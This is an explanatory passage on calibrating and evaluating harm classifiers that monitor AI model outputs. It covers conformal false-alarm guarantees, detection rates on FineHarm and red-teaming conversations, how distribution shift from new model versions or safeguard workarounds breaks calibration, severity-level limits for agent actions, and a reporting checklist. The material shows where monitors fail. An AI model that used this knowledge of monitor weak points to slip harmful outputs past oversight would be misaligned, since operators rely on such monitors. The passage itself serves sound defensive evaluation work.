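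The guarantee limits the false alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a particular threshold can still exceed the limit. With calibration sets of 100 independent harmless outputs, a 5% limit and no tied scores, the true rate would be above 5% for about 44% of sets and above 7% for about 16%. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which requires an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate to stay within the limit. This keeps the rate within the limit for all but a chosen share of calibration sets, but it usually detects less and needs more data.

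Both versions kept false alarms under control in tests on harmful outputs, but how many harmful outputs they caught depended on the classifier that supplied the scores. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, deeplearning.ai's summary of the work, reports results at a false alarm limit of 20%. The monitor caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs on FineHarm, using a classifier trained on that dataset. It caught 32% on Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, using Llama Guard, while a more complex monitor using the same scores caught 54%. Flagging conversations at random would catch 20%, so the simpler monitor was barely useful with Llama Guard even though it met the false alarm limit.

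The guarantee also requires the calibration outputs and later traffic to come from the same distribution. A new version of the assistant or a new way of getting around its safeguards can break that condition, so the operator needs to recalibrate after such changes.

Schirmer and colleagues use safe-or-unsafe labels, but the method can limit misses at each severity level separately. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does something similar for AI agents' tool calls, with a separate threshold and risk limit for each kind of field in a call. For severity, an operator could calibrate a separate threshold for each level's allowed miss rate and use the lowest, which satisfies every limit. Rare levels again make this difficult. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% at level 3 requires at least 99 level-3 outputs for calibration, and with exactly 99 the classifier has to catch them all.

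The limit's denominator also matters. *CORA* (2026) applies the method to agents that operate mobile apps and limits harmful actions carried out as a share of all actions. If only 1% of proposed actions are harmful, an agent that blocks nothing already meets a 1% limit. A limit on the share of severe actions that get through is much stricter.

### What to report

An evaluation of a harm classifier with graded labels should include the following:

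- **The rubric.** Give the definition of each level, say whether the label describes the response alone or the response to its prompt, and report who assigned the labels and how well they agreed.
- **The level mix.** State how many outputs and how many different prompts the test set has at each level, how the evaluator selected them, and any other mix used for weighting.
- **The pairwise AUCs.** Show the full table with the number of outputs behind each value, and separate pairs within a topic from pairs across topics.
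- **One graded coefficient.** Name it, give the weight of each kind of pair and the rule for ties, and confirm that the evaluator chose it before seeing the results.
- **Intervals.** Resample whole prompts where they have several responses, and give an interval for the difference between two classifiers as well as for each one.
- **Detection at the working threshold.** Say how and on what data the operator set the threshold. Then give the false alarm rate on separate data and the detection rate at each level as counts, such as 37 of 40.
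- **Costs, if the choice of classifier or threshold depends on them.** List the cost of a miss at each level and of a false alarm, the assumed traffic mix, and how far the costs could change before the choice did.
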